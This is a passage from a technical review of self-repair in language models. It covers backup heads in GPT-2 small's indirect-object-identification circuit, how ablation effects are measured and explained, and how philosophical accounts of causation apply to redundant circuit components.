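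Completeness and minimality concern damaged versions of the model. A backup head can be included in the circuit because of what it does after other heads are removed, even if it contributes almost nothing on an ordinary run. A head's inclusion in a complete and minimal circuit is therefore weak evidence that it carries out its step in the unmodified model.

### How much each group of heads contributes

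Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) break down the compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They zero-ablated the same three name movers and measured each group of heads' direct contribution to the logit difference before and after. The row for everything else and the last column are calculated from their unrounded figures.

| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
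| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The removal eliminates a direct contribution of 2.52, but the logit difference falls by only 0.28. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the eight backup heads, though by their own figures those heads supply only about half of the compensation. The other half comes from the remaining 133 heads, whose combined contribution to the logit difference was negative before the removal and positive afterwards. These include the two negative name movers, which probably account for much of the change, given what Wang and colleagues saw them do, but the total for the 133 heads doesn't show how much.

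Head 10.6, one of the backup heads, already puts 0.29 of its attention on the correct name in the intact model, but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. When the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21.

To test whether the backup heads' response matters, the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight backup heads at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.72, which confirms that the response sustains part of the behaviour. About two thirds of the original logit difference remained even with the name movers removed and the backup heads' outputs unchanged.

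The loss of 0.57 is smaller than the 1.11 that the backup heads appeared to add. One possible reason is that the final normalisation rescales every head's contribution after an ablation, even if the head's output hasn't changed. Other components may also compensate when the backup heads are held fixed.

### Why the measured loss varies

A fall of 0.28 from 2.57 is 11%, about twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported. The two experiments used different prompts and ablation methods.

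Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates and mean ablation. Gong and colleagues used a single template, four random samples of 96 prompts each, and zero ablation. The choice of prompts alone changes the intact model's lead, which is 3.56 on one set and 2.57 on the other.

Erramilli applied both kinds of ablation to the same prompts, which helps to separate the two factors. Erramilli's mean ablation averages over ordinary IOI sentences, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

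| Study | Prompts | Ablation | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15 templates | Mean | about −0.18 |
| Gong and colleagues | 1 template | Zero | −0.28 |
| Erramilli | 1 template | Mean | −0.46 |
| Erramilli | 8 conditions | Mean | −0.30 |
| Erramilli | 8 conditions | Zero | about +0.12 |

The first figure is 5% of 3.56, and the last follows from Erramilli's published totals and interaction terms. Switching from mean to zero ablation on the same eight conditions changes the result by about 0.42, enough to turn a small loss into a small gain.

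Zero ablation did less damage than mean ablation in that comparison, but Gong and colleagues found more damage with zero ablation than Wang and colleagues found with mean ablation. The ablation method alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the gap between 5% and 11%, and the difference in prompts is a more likely explanation. Running both methods on both sets of prompts would settle the question.

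The measured effect varies a little even within one study. In a separate experiment, Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in stages, and removing them completely lowered the logit difference by about 9%, from 2.58 to 2.36. The finding that most of the behaviour survives is more reliable than any particular percentage. *ObserverBench* (2026), which tests how well researchers can predict the effects of interventions, also reproduces the backup behaviour by mean-ablating whole groups of heads.

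### Are they really backups?

The backup heads contribute to the output even in the intact model, although Wang and colleagues describe them roughly as parts held in reserve until another fails. Together, the eight heads contribute 0.57 to a logit difference of 2.57, or about 22% of it. Gong and colleagues found that they give an average of 0.19 of their attention to the right name, compared with 0.03 for other heads. The backup heads' outputs also grow gradually as the name movers weaken. When the researchers reduced the name movers' outputs by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the size of the backup heads' outputs grew by about 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%.

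Rushing and Nanda give a more direct reason to doubt the label. On more general text, they saw backup heads moving names without ablation. The heads also began to move names when the researchers fed them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that on IOI the name movers usually act on it first. That order is impossible for heads 9.0 and 9.7, which are no later in the model than the name movers. Rushing and Nanda give no figures for either observation, so it isn't clear how often backup heads move names on ordinary text, or whether all eight do.

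Gong and colleagues provide some independent support. They searched the intact model for heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy what they attend to, without using information from ablations. The three heads in this family with the largest direct contributions were the three name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. They set aside members whose contributions came close to those three, which left five weaker heads. Wang and colleagues had listed three of these as backups, but not the other two, 11.1 and 11.6. After the name movers were removed, the contributions of the five weaker heads increased more than those of similar heads outside the family.

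The evidence fits a family of name movers of varying strength, some of which contribute little on IOI prompts. Wang and colleagues note that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant components, but that components are more likely to look redundant when researchers study only a small part of what the model learned. A head that is a backup on IOI could be a primary component on other text. This explanation is more convincing for the four heads that already behaved like name movers than for heads 11.2 and 9.7, which favoured the wrong name.

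### The dropout hypothesis

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout produced the backup heads but did not test this. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout cannot be the general cause. It could still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2 small, and testing that would require training two copies of the model that differ only in whether they use dropout.

If the backup heads move names on other text, training would preserve them because they are useful there, whether or not the model ever had to work with missing parts.

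## What produces the compensation

Since dropout isn't the general cause, compensation is probably a by-product of something the model does anyway. Researchers have proposed several explanations, including the arithmetic of the model's last step and later heads that respond to the same cue as the ablated head. More than one can apply to the same ablation, and only some of them imply that the model has a second way of computing the answer.

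### Rescaling by the final normalisation

The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its overall size, which Rushing and Nanda call S in the intact run and S′ after an ablation. S′ is usually smaller than S because components that promote the right answer tend to write in similar directions. Removing one component's output therefore shortens the summed vector, and replacing it with output from an unrelated prompt rarely lengthens the vector again. Dividing by this smaller number makes every remaining contribution to the logits larger.

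For a head with nothing after it except this normalisation, the logit after the ablation is (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE), where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Subtracting the original logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

The first term is the boost to the existing logit, and the second is the slightly magnified loss of the head's own contribution.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The self-repair formula gives 0.19, so nearly two fifths of the loss is recovered even though no other component changed its output. The 0.20 boost depends on the whole logit rather than on the head's contribution, so it offsets a larger fraction of the loss when the head is weak. If the head had contributed only 0.15, removing it with the same S/S′ would have raised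 the logit by about 0.05.

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio S/S′ for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been promoting that token.

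Across models and many layers, the researchers estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. They warn that this is only a rough indication. It relies on the same clipped percentages as their other averages, and the repair on a single token is often larger than the head's entire direct effect. They therefore note that the result could almost be read as normalisation repairing everything in 30% of cases and little in the rest. Elsewhere the paper gives 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a model restores 60% of a direct effect, then 30% of the direct effect is half of the repair.

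Normalisation also can't explain why a model keeps giving the right answer. It multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can enlarge Mary's remaining lead over John but can't create one. Experimenters can remove this kind of repair by freezing the normalisation at its value from the intact run.

### Erasure that stops

Self-repair can also occur because ablating a component stops a later one from counteracting it. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component adds *x* to a logit, and a later one responds by adding −0.7*x*, so together they add 0.3*x*. If the experimenter zero-ablates the early component, the later one's contribution also goes to zero. The logit falls by only 0.3*x*, although the early component's direct effect was *x*, so the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7*x*.

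This repair occurs only if the later component reads the earlier one's output. If a third component drove both, the later component would still write −0.7*x* after the ablation, and no repair would occur.

McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, selected the tokens on which that layer repaired the most, and identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each token. On most of these tokens, the neuron lowered the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole almost always raised the correct logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the neuron's negative effect.

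A few neurons can account for much of the repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet on more than 40% of the tokens tested, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect. The neurons involved vary between prompts, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest a link with suppression neurons, which lower the probability of particular groups of related tokens. If so, which neurons compensate would depend on which tokens the ablated head was promoting.

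Erasure by a few neurons doesn't account for all the changes in these layers. About 60% of the neurons hardly responded to the ablation. The other 40% changed slightly, some in each direction, and their effects largely cancelled out. In Llama-7B, only the strongest repairing neuron typically opposed the correct token in the intact model, so the other top neurons were probably not erasing.

When repair happens only because other components stop opposing the early component's output, none of them has taken over the ablated component's work. The drop of 0.3*x* correctly measures the early component's net effect, and *x* correctly measures how much it wrote.

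### Copy suppression

The best understood case of erasure is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. *Copy Suppression* examines what this head does on ordinary text. On "All's fair in love and", for example:

1. Earlier components predict "love", because it has already appeared.
2. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love".
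3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

On IOI prompts, the head suppresses the copied word "Mary" in the same way, even though it is the right answer. This suppression weakens when the name movers are removed.

Much of the evidence comes from the model's weights. The researchers calculated which logits would fall if the head attended to a single token. For 85% of the vocabulary, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell the most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to if the residual stream contained only a prediction of one token. For 96% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself. This match was weaker when the researchers replaced the prediction with the model's representation of the same token as an input. That is evidence against the explanation that the head was simply matching similar vectors, which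 was possible because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them.

They then removed everything the head does except these two behaviours and ran the model on ordinary web text. The two behaviours accounted for 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

#### Its share of the repair on IOI

The researchers tested how much copy suppression contributes to self-repair by ablating the name movers and measuring how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total. This helps fill a gap in Gong and colleagues' figures, which include the negative heads in a group of 133 that supplied about half of the compensation.

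The researchers also tested whether the negative heads were responding to the name movers. They replaced only the input that the negative heads received from the name movers, using values from a prompt with unrelated names. The negative heads normally attend more to the correct name than to the repeated one. After the replacement, this difference in attention was 0.08 for head 10.7 and almost zero for head 11.10.

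In the weight analysis, which covered 141 names, the name movers' output draws the negative heads' attention towards a copied name but keeps the backup heads' attention away from it.

It is unclear exactly what suppresses the backup heads. Most of them hardly changed their contribution when the researchers tested the obvious candidate, the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary", by removing only that part from what later heads received. Even for head 10.7, the rest of the name movers' output had slightly more influence on attention than this part.

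#### Why a model would have such a head

Researchers don't know why training produces heads that suppress copied words. One theory, which Wang and colleagues also suggested, is that they prevent overconfidence. Removing head 10.7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Another theory is that they correct a crude tendency to repeat recent words, as in the "love" example. Under either theory, the heads would be useful in the intact model, and the repair would be a side effect. The researchers also found copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

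### A cue that later heads can also answer

Copy suppression explains why opposition weakens, but not why the backup heads can copy names. Rushing and Nanda propose that the iterative inference hypothesis explains this. Under this hypothesis, many layers each refine a draft of the final answer in the stream, rather than preparing intermediate results for the next layer.

Suppose an early component writes a cue to the residual stream that a name should be copied, and several heads in different layers can respond to it. The first head copies the name and probably also writes a signal that the task is done, which keeps the later heads from copying it too. If an experimenter ablates the first head, the cue is still there but the signal is missing, so a later head copies the name instead, without any part of the model having to detect the damage.

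In support, Rushing and Nanda cite their experiment in which the backup heads began to copy names when given the name movers' usual input. This transplant is equivalent to zero-ablating every attention head and MLP layer in between, so it is itself a very large ablation. It also doesn't show that the name movers' output normally stops the backup heads from copying names, although the weight analysis in *Copy Suppression* suggests that it does.

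In another experiment, researchers added a head's output to the stream that the same head reads and ran the model again. Some heads then contributed less to the correct token. In one such head in GPT-2 Medium, the reduction grew as the researchers added one, three and then five times the original output. They call these heads self-repressing and suggest that the heads' output may include a signal that the task is done. Another possible explanation is that when the added vector is large, normalising the stream at the head's input shrinks the other information in it. That can't explain every case, because other heads contributed more after the same treatment.

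Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the iterative inference hypothesis, including the apparent lack of repair for previous token and induction heads. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit are another problem for it, because they depend on the result of one earlier step and supply a specific input to a later one. It is hard to see how a model could repeat such a chain across many layers. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks may be so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, while others are too complex to repeat. If so, iterative inference would mainly describe final steps such as name moving. The name movers and their backups would then be alternative ways to perform the last step, and both would rely on the same earlier steps.

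### Compensation as a standing coefficient

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of these observations have a single explanation. In their account, later parts of the model always respond to an important component, at a fixed rate. An ablation changes that response by changing the component's signal, without switching anything on.

An ordinary ablation can't test this because it only compares the model with and without the component. A part that activates when the signal disappears and a part that responds in proportion to the signal could look the same in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps.

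#### The dose axis

In their true-or-false task, each prompt *x* has a partner *x′*, which makes the same kind of statement about the same subject but has the opposite truth value. The core is the one or two neurons that matter most for the verdict in each model. If a core neuron has activation *a*(*x*) on the prompt and *a*(*x′*) on its partner, let

- *m* = (*a*(*x*) + *a*(*x′*)) / 2
- Δ = *a*(*x′*) − *a*(*x*)

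The experimenter sets the neuron's activation to

*a*(λ) = *m* − (λ/2) Δ

where λ is the dose. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so *m* is 3 and Δ is −4. On the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the activation at 5. A dose of 0 sets it to 3, which carries no information about which statement the model is reading. A dose of −1 sets it to 1, the value for the false statement.

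Any fixed replacement value *v* corresponds to a dose of 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ. Zero ablation in this example is a dose of −1.5. It reverses the neuron's signal instead of removing it, and the reversal is stronger than the one the false statement would produce.

Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference prompts include equal numbers of true and false statements, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction on individual pairs. Resample ablation from a similar set gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the other prompt has the same truth value.

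This might explain some of the large variation in self-repair that Rushing and Nanda found between tokens. They used the same kind of replacement on every token, but the dose may have varied widely. Ahmad and colleagues have not tested this on ordinary text, where prompts don't come in matched pairs.

#### The nested intervention

Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another. The outer one sets the dose in the core, and the inner one measures the contribution of a later direction *r*, a fixed vector that a single neuron or part of an attention head writes. They replace *r*'s value with the value it takes on the partner prompt, whose core has received the mirror-image dose, and recompute everything after it. The contribution E is how much the right verdict's lead falls, so *r* supports the right verdict when E is positive and opposes it when E is negative.

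For doses between +1 and −1, they find that

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here γ is the rate at which the contribution changes with the core's signal, and own is the contribution at a dose of 0. At that dose the core has the same value on both prompts, so whatever *r* contributes must come from information that reached it by another route. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A direction with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

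One neuron in the last layer of Mistral 7B has own = −0.39 and γ = −0.40. The formula gives:

| Dose | Signal in the core | Contribution to the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Normal | −0.79 |
| 0 | None | −0.39 |
| −1 | That of the opposite statement | about 0 |

An ablation with a dose of 0 would raise this neuron's contribution by 0.40. That increase would count as repair, even though the neuron pushes against the correct verdict both before and after the ablation.

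#### What they found

The researchers tested 81 later directions across their four models. They had chosen these directions from the weights alone, because each promotes or suppresses words related to truth and falsity. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

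They then tested doses of +½ and −½, which they had not used to fit the lines. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation at these doses, depending on the model. The response was also present in the base models, before instruction tuning.

The size of the compensation varies greatly between models. When the core was fully swapped in Gemma 2, a single counterweight neuron recovered about 17% of the loss on true statements and 25% on false ones. In Llama 3, holding back the most prominent counterweight changed the remaining lead on true statements by less than 2%.

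Ahmad and colleagues also tested the IOI circuit, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged. Ten other heads in the circuit come late enough to read the core's output. Seven of them followed the formula, all as counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times that of the next head. The other negative head, 11.10, gave a curved response, which became a straight line when the researchers controlled head 10.7 together with the core. The last two, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too close to zero to count.

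Ahmad and colleagues checked one neuron in each of three models and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30%, because swapping a signal for its opposite need not shrink the residual stream, whereas deleting it usually does. Ahmad and colleagues say that deletion experiments still need to control for normalisation.

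#### Limits of the result

Apart from IOI, the evidence comes from one task with a single answer position, so it is unknown how far the result extends to longer outputs. The ratio of counterweights to relays also depends on which directions are chosen.

The data support a smooth, roughly proportional response but don't establish a precise law. A curve through the three fitted doses predicted the two intermediate ones better than the straight line did, and the response levels off beyond a dose of −1.

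The size of γ can be partly predicted from the weights by measuring how closely the core's output lines up with what a later direction reads. This suggests the coupling is a property of the trained model. But the same measure predicts a direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it isn't specific to compensation.

### Switched on or released?

The names "backup head" and "Hydra effect" suggest components that stay inactive until another component is ablated. Gong and colleagues give a formal proposition about such dormant backups. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that ablation releases an influence that was already present.

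If an experimenter weakens a component gradually, a dormant part should stay at its resting level until the signal falls below some threshold, while a part with a standing coupling should respond from the start. Most directions in the four larger models responded from the start, as did the backup heads when Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in stages. Still, Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out parts that have almost no coupling in the intact model and activate only after an ablation.

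If an ablation does switch on a dormant component that then produces the answer, that component must get its information from somewhere other than the ablated part, so the model must have a second route to the answer. The model doesn't need a second route if the ablation only removes an existing opposing contribution. In the example with +*x* and −0.7*x*, nothing else in the model computes what the early component computed.

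But a counterweight can also be part of a second route, because the label depends only on γ. One direction in a Mistral attention head has γ = −0.08 and own = +0.30, so it adds 0.22 to the right verdict's lead in the intact model and 0.30 when the core carries no signal. The core's signal normally reduces this direction's contribution slightly, but the direction still supports the right verdict with information from elsewhere. Name mover 10.0 also counts as a counterweight by its slope, although it copies the right name in the intact model. An experimenter looking for a second route needs to check own, the contribution that remains when the core's signal is gone.

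On IOI, both kinds of compensation occur. Head 10.7 compensates mostly by suppressing the right name less, while the eight backup heads promote that name more than they already did in the intact model. At least some of the backup heads copy the name directly from the earlier text, so GPT-2 small has a second route for the last step. This route uses the same earlier steps as the first.

It is less clear that a standing coupling explains how these backup heads respond. Of the three heads in layer 10 that most resemble name movers, Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for 10.1 or 10.6 and only a slight one for 10.10. Yet head 10.6's contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers. With different reference values, however, all ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues tested had reliable slopes.

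The difference between swapping and deleting might explain this. Swapping the names changes which name the name movers write, but preserves whatever their outputs share across the two prompts. If that shared part includes a signal that some name has already been copied, the signal survives at every dose between +1 and −1, and the backup heads stay held back. Deleting the name movers removes the signal. This would also fit the finding in *Copy Suppression* that the part of the output that promotes "Mary" isn't what restrains most backup heads. An experimenter could test this by deleting only the shared part of the outputs.

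## Kinds of redundancy, and what it means for one path to be the cause

GPT-2 small has two groups of heads that can carry out the last step of IOI, and removing the main group barely changes the answer. Two such groups can combine in several ways, and each way produces different results in patching experiments. How they combine also affects whether it makes sense to call one group the path that computes the behaviour.

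### Four arrangements

Suppose two components feed a third, the receiver, which determines the output.

- In an AND gate, the receiver responds only if both inputs are present.
- In an OR gate, either input is enough, and both are active in the intact run.
- In an ADDER gate, the receiver adds its inputs up, so each one makes its own difference whatever the other does.
- In a backup arrangement, a primary component is active and keeps a second component silent. The second component takes over if the primary's output goes missing.

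The names of the three gates come from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, who also built each gate in a toy transformer with one layer and two heads. A head outputs 1 when active and 0 when ablated. If *x* is the sum of the two outputs, the receiver computes:

- AND: ReLU(*x* − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)
- ADDER: ReLU(*x*), with the second head's output raised to 1.5

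ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone.

A backup needs a different model, because the second component's output has to depend on the first's. In a minimal version, adapted from the self-repair model of McGrath and colleagues, a signal *u* is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The primary component outputs *p* = *u*. The backup outputs *q* = *u* if *p* is 0, and *q* = 0 otherwise. The final output is *p* + *q*.

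The following table gives the output before and after patching a single component.

| Arrangement | Component patched | Noising (clean run) | Denoising (corrupted run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Either input | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | Either input | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | First input | 2.5 → 1.5 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | Second input | 2.5 → 1 | 0 → 1.5 |
| Backup | Primary | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Backup | Backup | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |

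Heimersheim and Nanda make the same predictions for AND and OR, and suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. This fits the primary component, which gives the same results as an OR input, but not the backup. Patching the backup changes nothing in either direction, as with a component irrelevant to the task. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score built from these quantities can distinguish them.

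Most measured repair is partial, so in practice noising the primary usually lowers the output somewhat.

Researchers can also use denoising to distinguish erasure from replacement, which they can't do with ablation alone. Denoising puts a component's clean value into a corrupted run. This has no effect if a later part always cancels the component's contribution (erasure), but it restores the full output if a later part takes over only when the component is missing (replacement).

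### What noising and denoising can recover

Chen and colleagues conclude that circuit discovery by noising finds every input of an AND or ADDER gate but can't recover a complete OR gate, because each input looks unnecessary while the other is present. Denoising finds every input of an OR or ADDER gate but can't recover a complete AND gate, because restoring one input has no effect while the other is still corrupted. Most search methods rely on noising, so they tend to miss OR gates.

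Noising searches differ in how much of an OR gate they find. ACDC, the method of Conmy and colleagues, tests edges one at a time and permanently removes those that seem not to matter. It removes the first OR edge it tests and keeps the second, which has become essential, so the order of testing determines which edge remains. EdgePruning, which adjusts all edges together to find a small faithful circuit, also keeps one edge, and which one depends on its random starting values. EAP uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect with all the others in place, and finds neither. All three methods behaved this way on the toy transformer.

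The smallest fully faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, so two equally faithful circuits can contain different components for the same step.

Chen and colleagues propose running both kinds of search:

1. Find one circuit by noising and another by denoising, with the same number of edges.
2. Label the edges found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.
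3. To get a single circuit, combine each edge's two scores and select edges on the result.

The circuits need to be the same size because a much larger noising circuit would include ADDER edges that fell just below the cutoff in the denoising search, and these would be mislabeled as AND.

They tested the procedure on GPT-2 small with three tasks: IOI, completing a date with a later year, and grammatical agreement. The labels passed a partial check. As expected, removing a second edge into the same receiver did little further damage for AND edges and much more for ADDER edges. Removing one OR edge also did little damage, but this is weaker evidence because an edge gets the OR label only if the noising search did not select it.

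At every size from 100 to 5,000 edges, deleting a combined circuit from the model hurt performance on the task more than deleting a noising circuit. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. On IOI, with 1,000 edges per circuit, pairs of noising circuits from EdgePruning differed by about 90 more edges on average than pairs of combined circuits. The gap was about 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for EAP. Faithfulness clearly improved only for EAP. Chen and colleagues concede that their contribution is mostly theoretical.

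They also matched the ACDC edges on IOI to the head classes that Wang and colleagues had described. AND gates mostly combine different classes. An induction head, for example, needs both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. OR gates almost always take their inputs from a single class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. This suggests that redundancy in IOI mostly comes from several heads being able to carry out the same step, rather than from alternative sequences of steps.

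ADDER gates contributed the most to the output. The number of gates of each type is weaker evidence about the model, because it depends heavily on the search method. ACDC found about the same number of edges of each type, while EdgePruning found mostly ADDER edges.

The procedure would miss a perfectly dormant backup. It patches edges rather than whole components, so when it noises the edge from the primary to the output, the backup still receives the primary's clean value and stays inactive. The output falls to 0, and the primary's edge gets the ADDER label. The backup's own edge carries 0 in both runs and appears in neither circuit.

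### Heads that are only partly redundant

Real components rarely fit a gate exactly. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use a graded measure instead, which they call the interaction:

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

In the table above, the interaction is +1 for an AND input, −1 for an OR input or a primary with a backup, and 0 for an ADDER input or a dormant backup.

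They measured the interaction for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with a corrupted prompt containing three unrelated names. Name mover 9.9 had a denoising effect of 2.58 but a noising effect of only 0.29, so its interaction was −2.28. That fits an OR input and a primary with a backup equally well. The duplicate token, previous token and induction heads had almost no effect under denoising and a positive interaction, like AND inputs. The negative name movers also had a positive interaction, although they push against the right answer. The sign of the interaction therefore isn't enough to identify the gate.

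The results also depend on the corrupted prompt. When it only swapped the names, the interactions nearly vanished, and noising and denoising ranked the heads in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92, compared with 0.51 for unrelated names). So a head can look like an AND input with one corrupted prompt and an ADDER input with another. The replacement value matters too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons.

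### When removing a cause changes nothing

If removing a component changes nothing, it is unclear in what sense the component could be producing the behaviour. Philosophers have long studied the same problem with ordinary events.

The simplest way to define what makes one path the cause is with a counterfactual test. In David Lewis's 1973 version, an event E depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. An ablation applies this test to a component. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has adopted the counterfactual theory without enough attention to its known problems.

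The standard examples involve two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw stones at a bottle.

In symmetric overdetermination, Suzy's and Billy's stones hit the bottle at the same moment, and either would have broken it alone. The bottle still breaks if only one throw is removed, so by the test, neither throw caused it to break.

In early preemption, Billy is about to throw, sees Suzy throw first, and puts his stone down. In late preemption, both children throw, but Suzy's stone arrives first and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle was. Only Suzy broke the bottle in both cases, but the test doesn't identify her throw as the cause, because the bottle would have broken without it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes preemption in general as two routes that could each have produced the outcome, where one operates and the other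 is prevented from operating.

An OR gate is a case of overdetermination, and a dormant backup is a case of preemption. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and adds that ablation would reveal the primary component but not the backup. This is right when the backup only partly compensates for the loss of the primary component. If it compensated fully, ablating either one alone would leave the output unchanged, so ablation would reveal neither.

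Early preemption fits the backup heads better than late preemption does, because the name movers' output seems to keep these heads from attending to the right name. Late preemption has no exact counterpart in a forward pass, because the model produces its answer only after every component has written its output. The nearest equivalent would be a head that copies the name whether or not the name movers have, followed by a layer that discounts the copy because the name is already there. Head 9.0 runs too early to respond to the name movers, so it could only be preempted in this second way. But *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that the head's effect is about the same with and without the name movers, which makes it more like an ADDER input.

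It is less clear how often strict overdetermination occurs. In 2024 Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. Causes in a neural network usually add up, so each one has a measurable effect. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues found are some evidence of strict overdetermination, but they come from a small model, and the search shows only that each edge's effect was below a threshold.

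Lewis tried to handle preemption with chains of dependence. Once Billy has put his stone down, the breakage depends on Suzy's stone being in the air, which depends on her throw. A similar experiment on a model would delete the primary component's output from the residual stream after the backup's layer has run. By then the backup has run without contributing, so the model no longer answers correctly.

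Chains of dependence don't help with late preemption, because Billy's stone is on its way until impact. Treating every such chain as causation also makes too many things causes. In an example by Ned Hall that Mueller discusses, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the boulder did not cause the survival.

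### Halpern and Pearl's definition

McGrath and colleagues asked whether the component responsible for an output is the layer that acts in the intact network or the parts that compensate after an ablation. They suggested that actual causality, the study of what caused an outcome on a particular occasion, might help answer this. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the best-known account of actual causality and have revised it several times.

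Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, set out the latest version. A set of variables X, with the values they actually had, is a cause of an outcome if:

1. X really had those values, and the outcome really occurred.
2. There is some set W of other variables such that, if X had taken different values while W kept its actual values, the outcome would not have occurred.
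3. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

In late preemption, the second condition distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. Billy's stone did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw makes no difference, whichever actual facts we hold fixed, because Suzy's stone still hits.

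The backup model works the same way. In the clean run, *p* is 1, *q* is 0 and the output is 1. Setting *p* to 0 while holding *q* at 0 makes the output 0, so the primary is a cause. Setting *q* to 1 only raises the output to 2, so the backup is not a cause.

In the OR gate, setting one input to 0 while the other keeps its actual value of 1 leaves the output at 1. Setting both to 0 changes the output to 0, so the two inputs are a cause only together.

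| Component | Removal alone | Halpern and Pearl |
|---|---|---|
| AND input | Cause | Cause |
| OR input | Not a cause | Part of a joint cause |
| ADDER input | Depends on the outcome chosen | Depends on the outcome chosen |
| Primary with a perfect backup | Not a cause | Cause |
| Dormant backup | Not a cause | Not a cause |

On this account, "the path that computes the behaviour" means the path whose removal would stop the behaviour if the backup stayed as it was in the intact run. This meaning is clear even when the backup makes the path dispensable. With an OR gate, no single path meets this definition.

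#### The name movers as a cause

For a language model, the experimenter first has to turn a continuous output into an outcome that either occurs or doesn't, such as "Mary" leading "John" by at least 1. In the experiments of Gong and colleagues, the lead in the intact model averaged 2.57. The definition strictly applies to one run at a time, but their averages can stand in for a typical prompt.

| Held at original outputs while the name movers are removed | Lead of the right name |
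|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.29 |
| The eight backup heads | about 1.72 |
| All other components | about 0.05 |

The last figure is the intact lead minus the name movers' direct contribution of 2.52. It is below 1, so the three name movers, or some smaller group of them, are a cause of the outcome. The backup heads are not, because subtracting their contribution of 0.57 would leave a lead of about 2.00. But they are not fully dormant in GPT-2 small, and they would also count as a cause if the outcome were a lead of at least 2.5. Which heads count as causes therefore partly depends on how much of the behaviour an experimenter sets out to explain.

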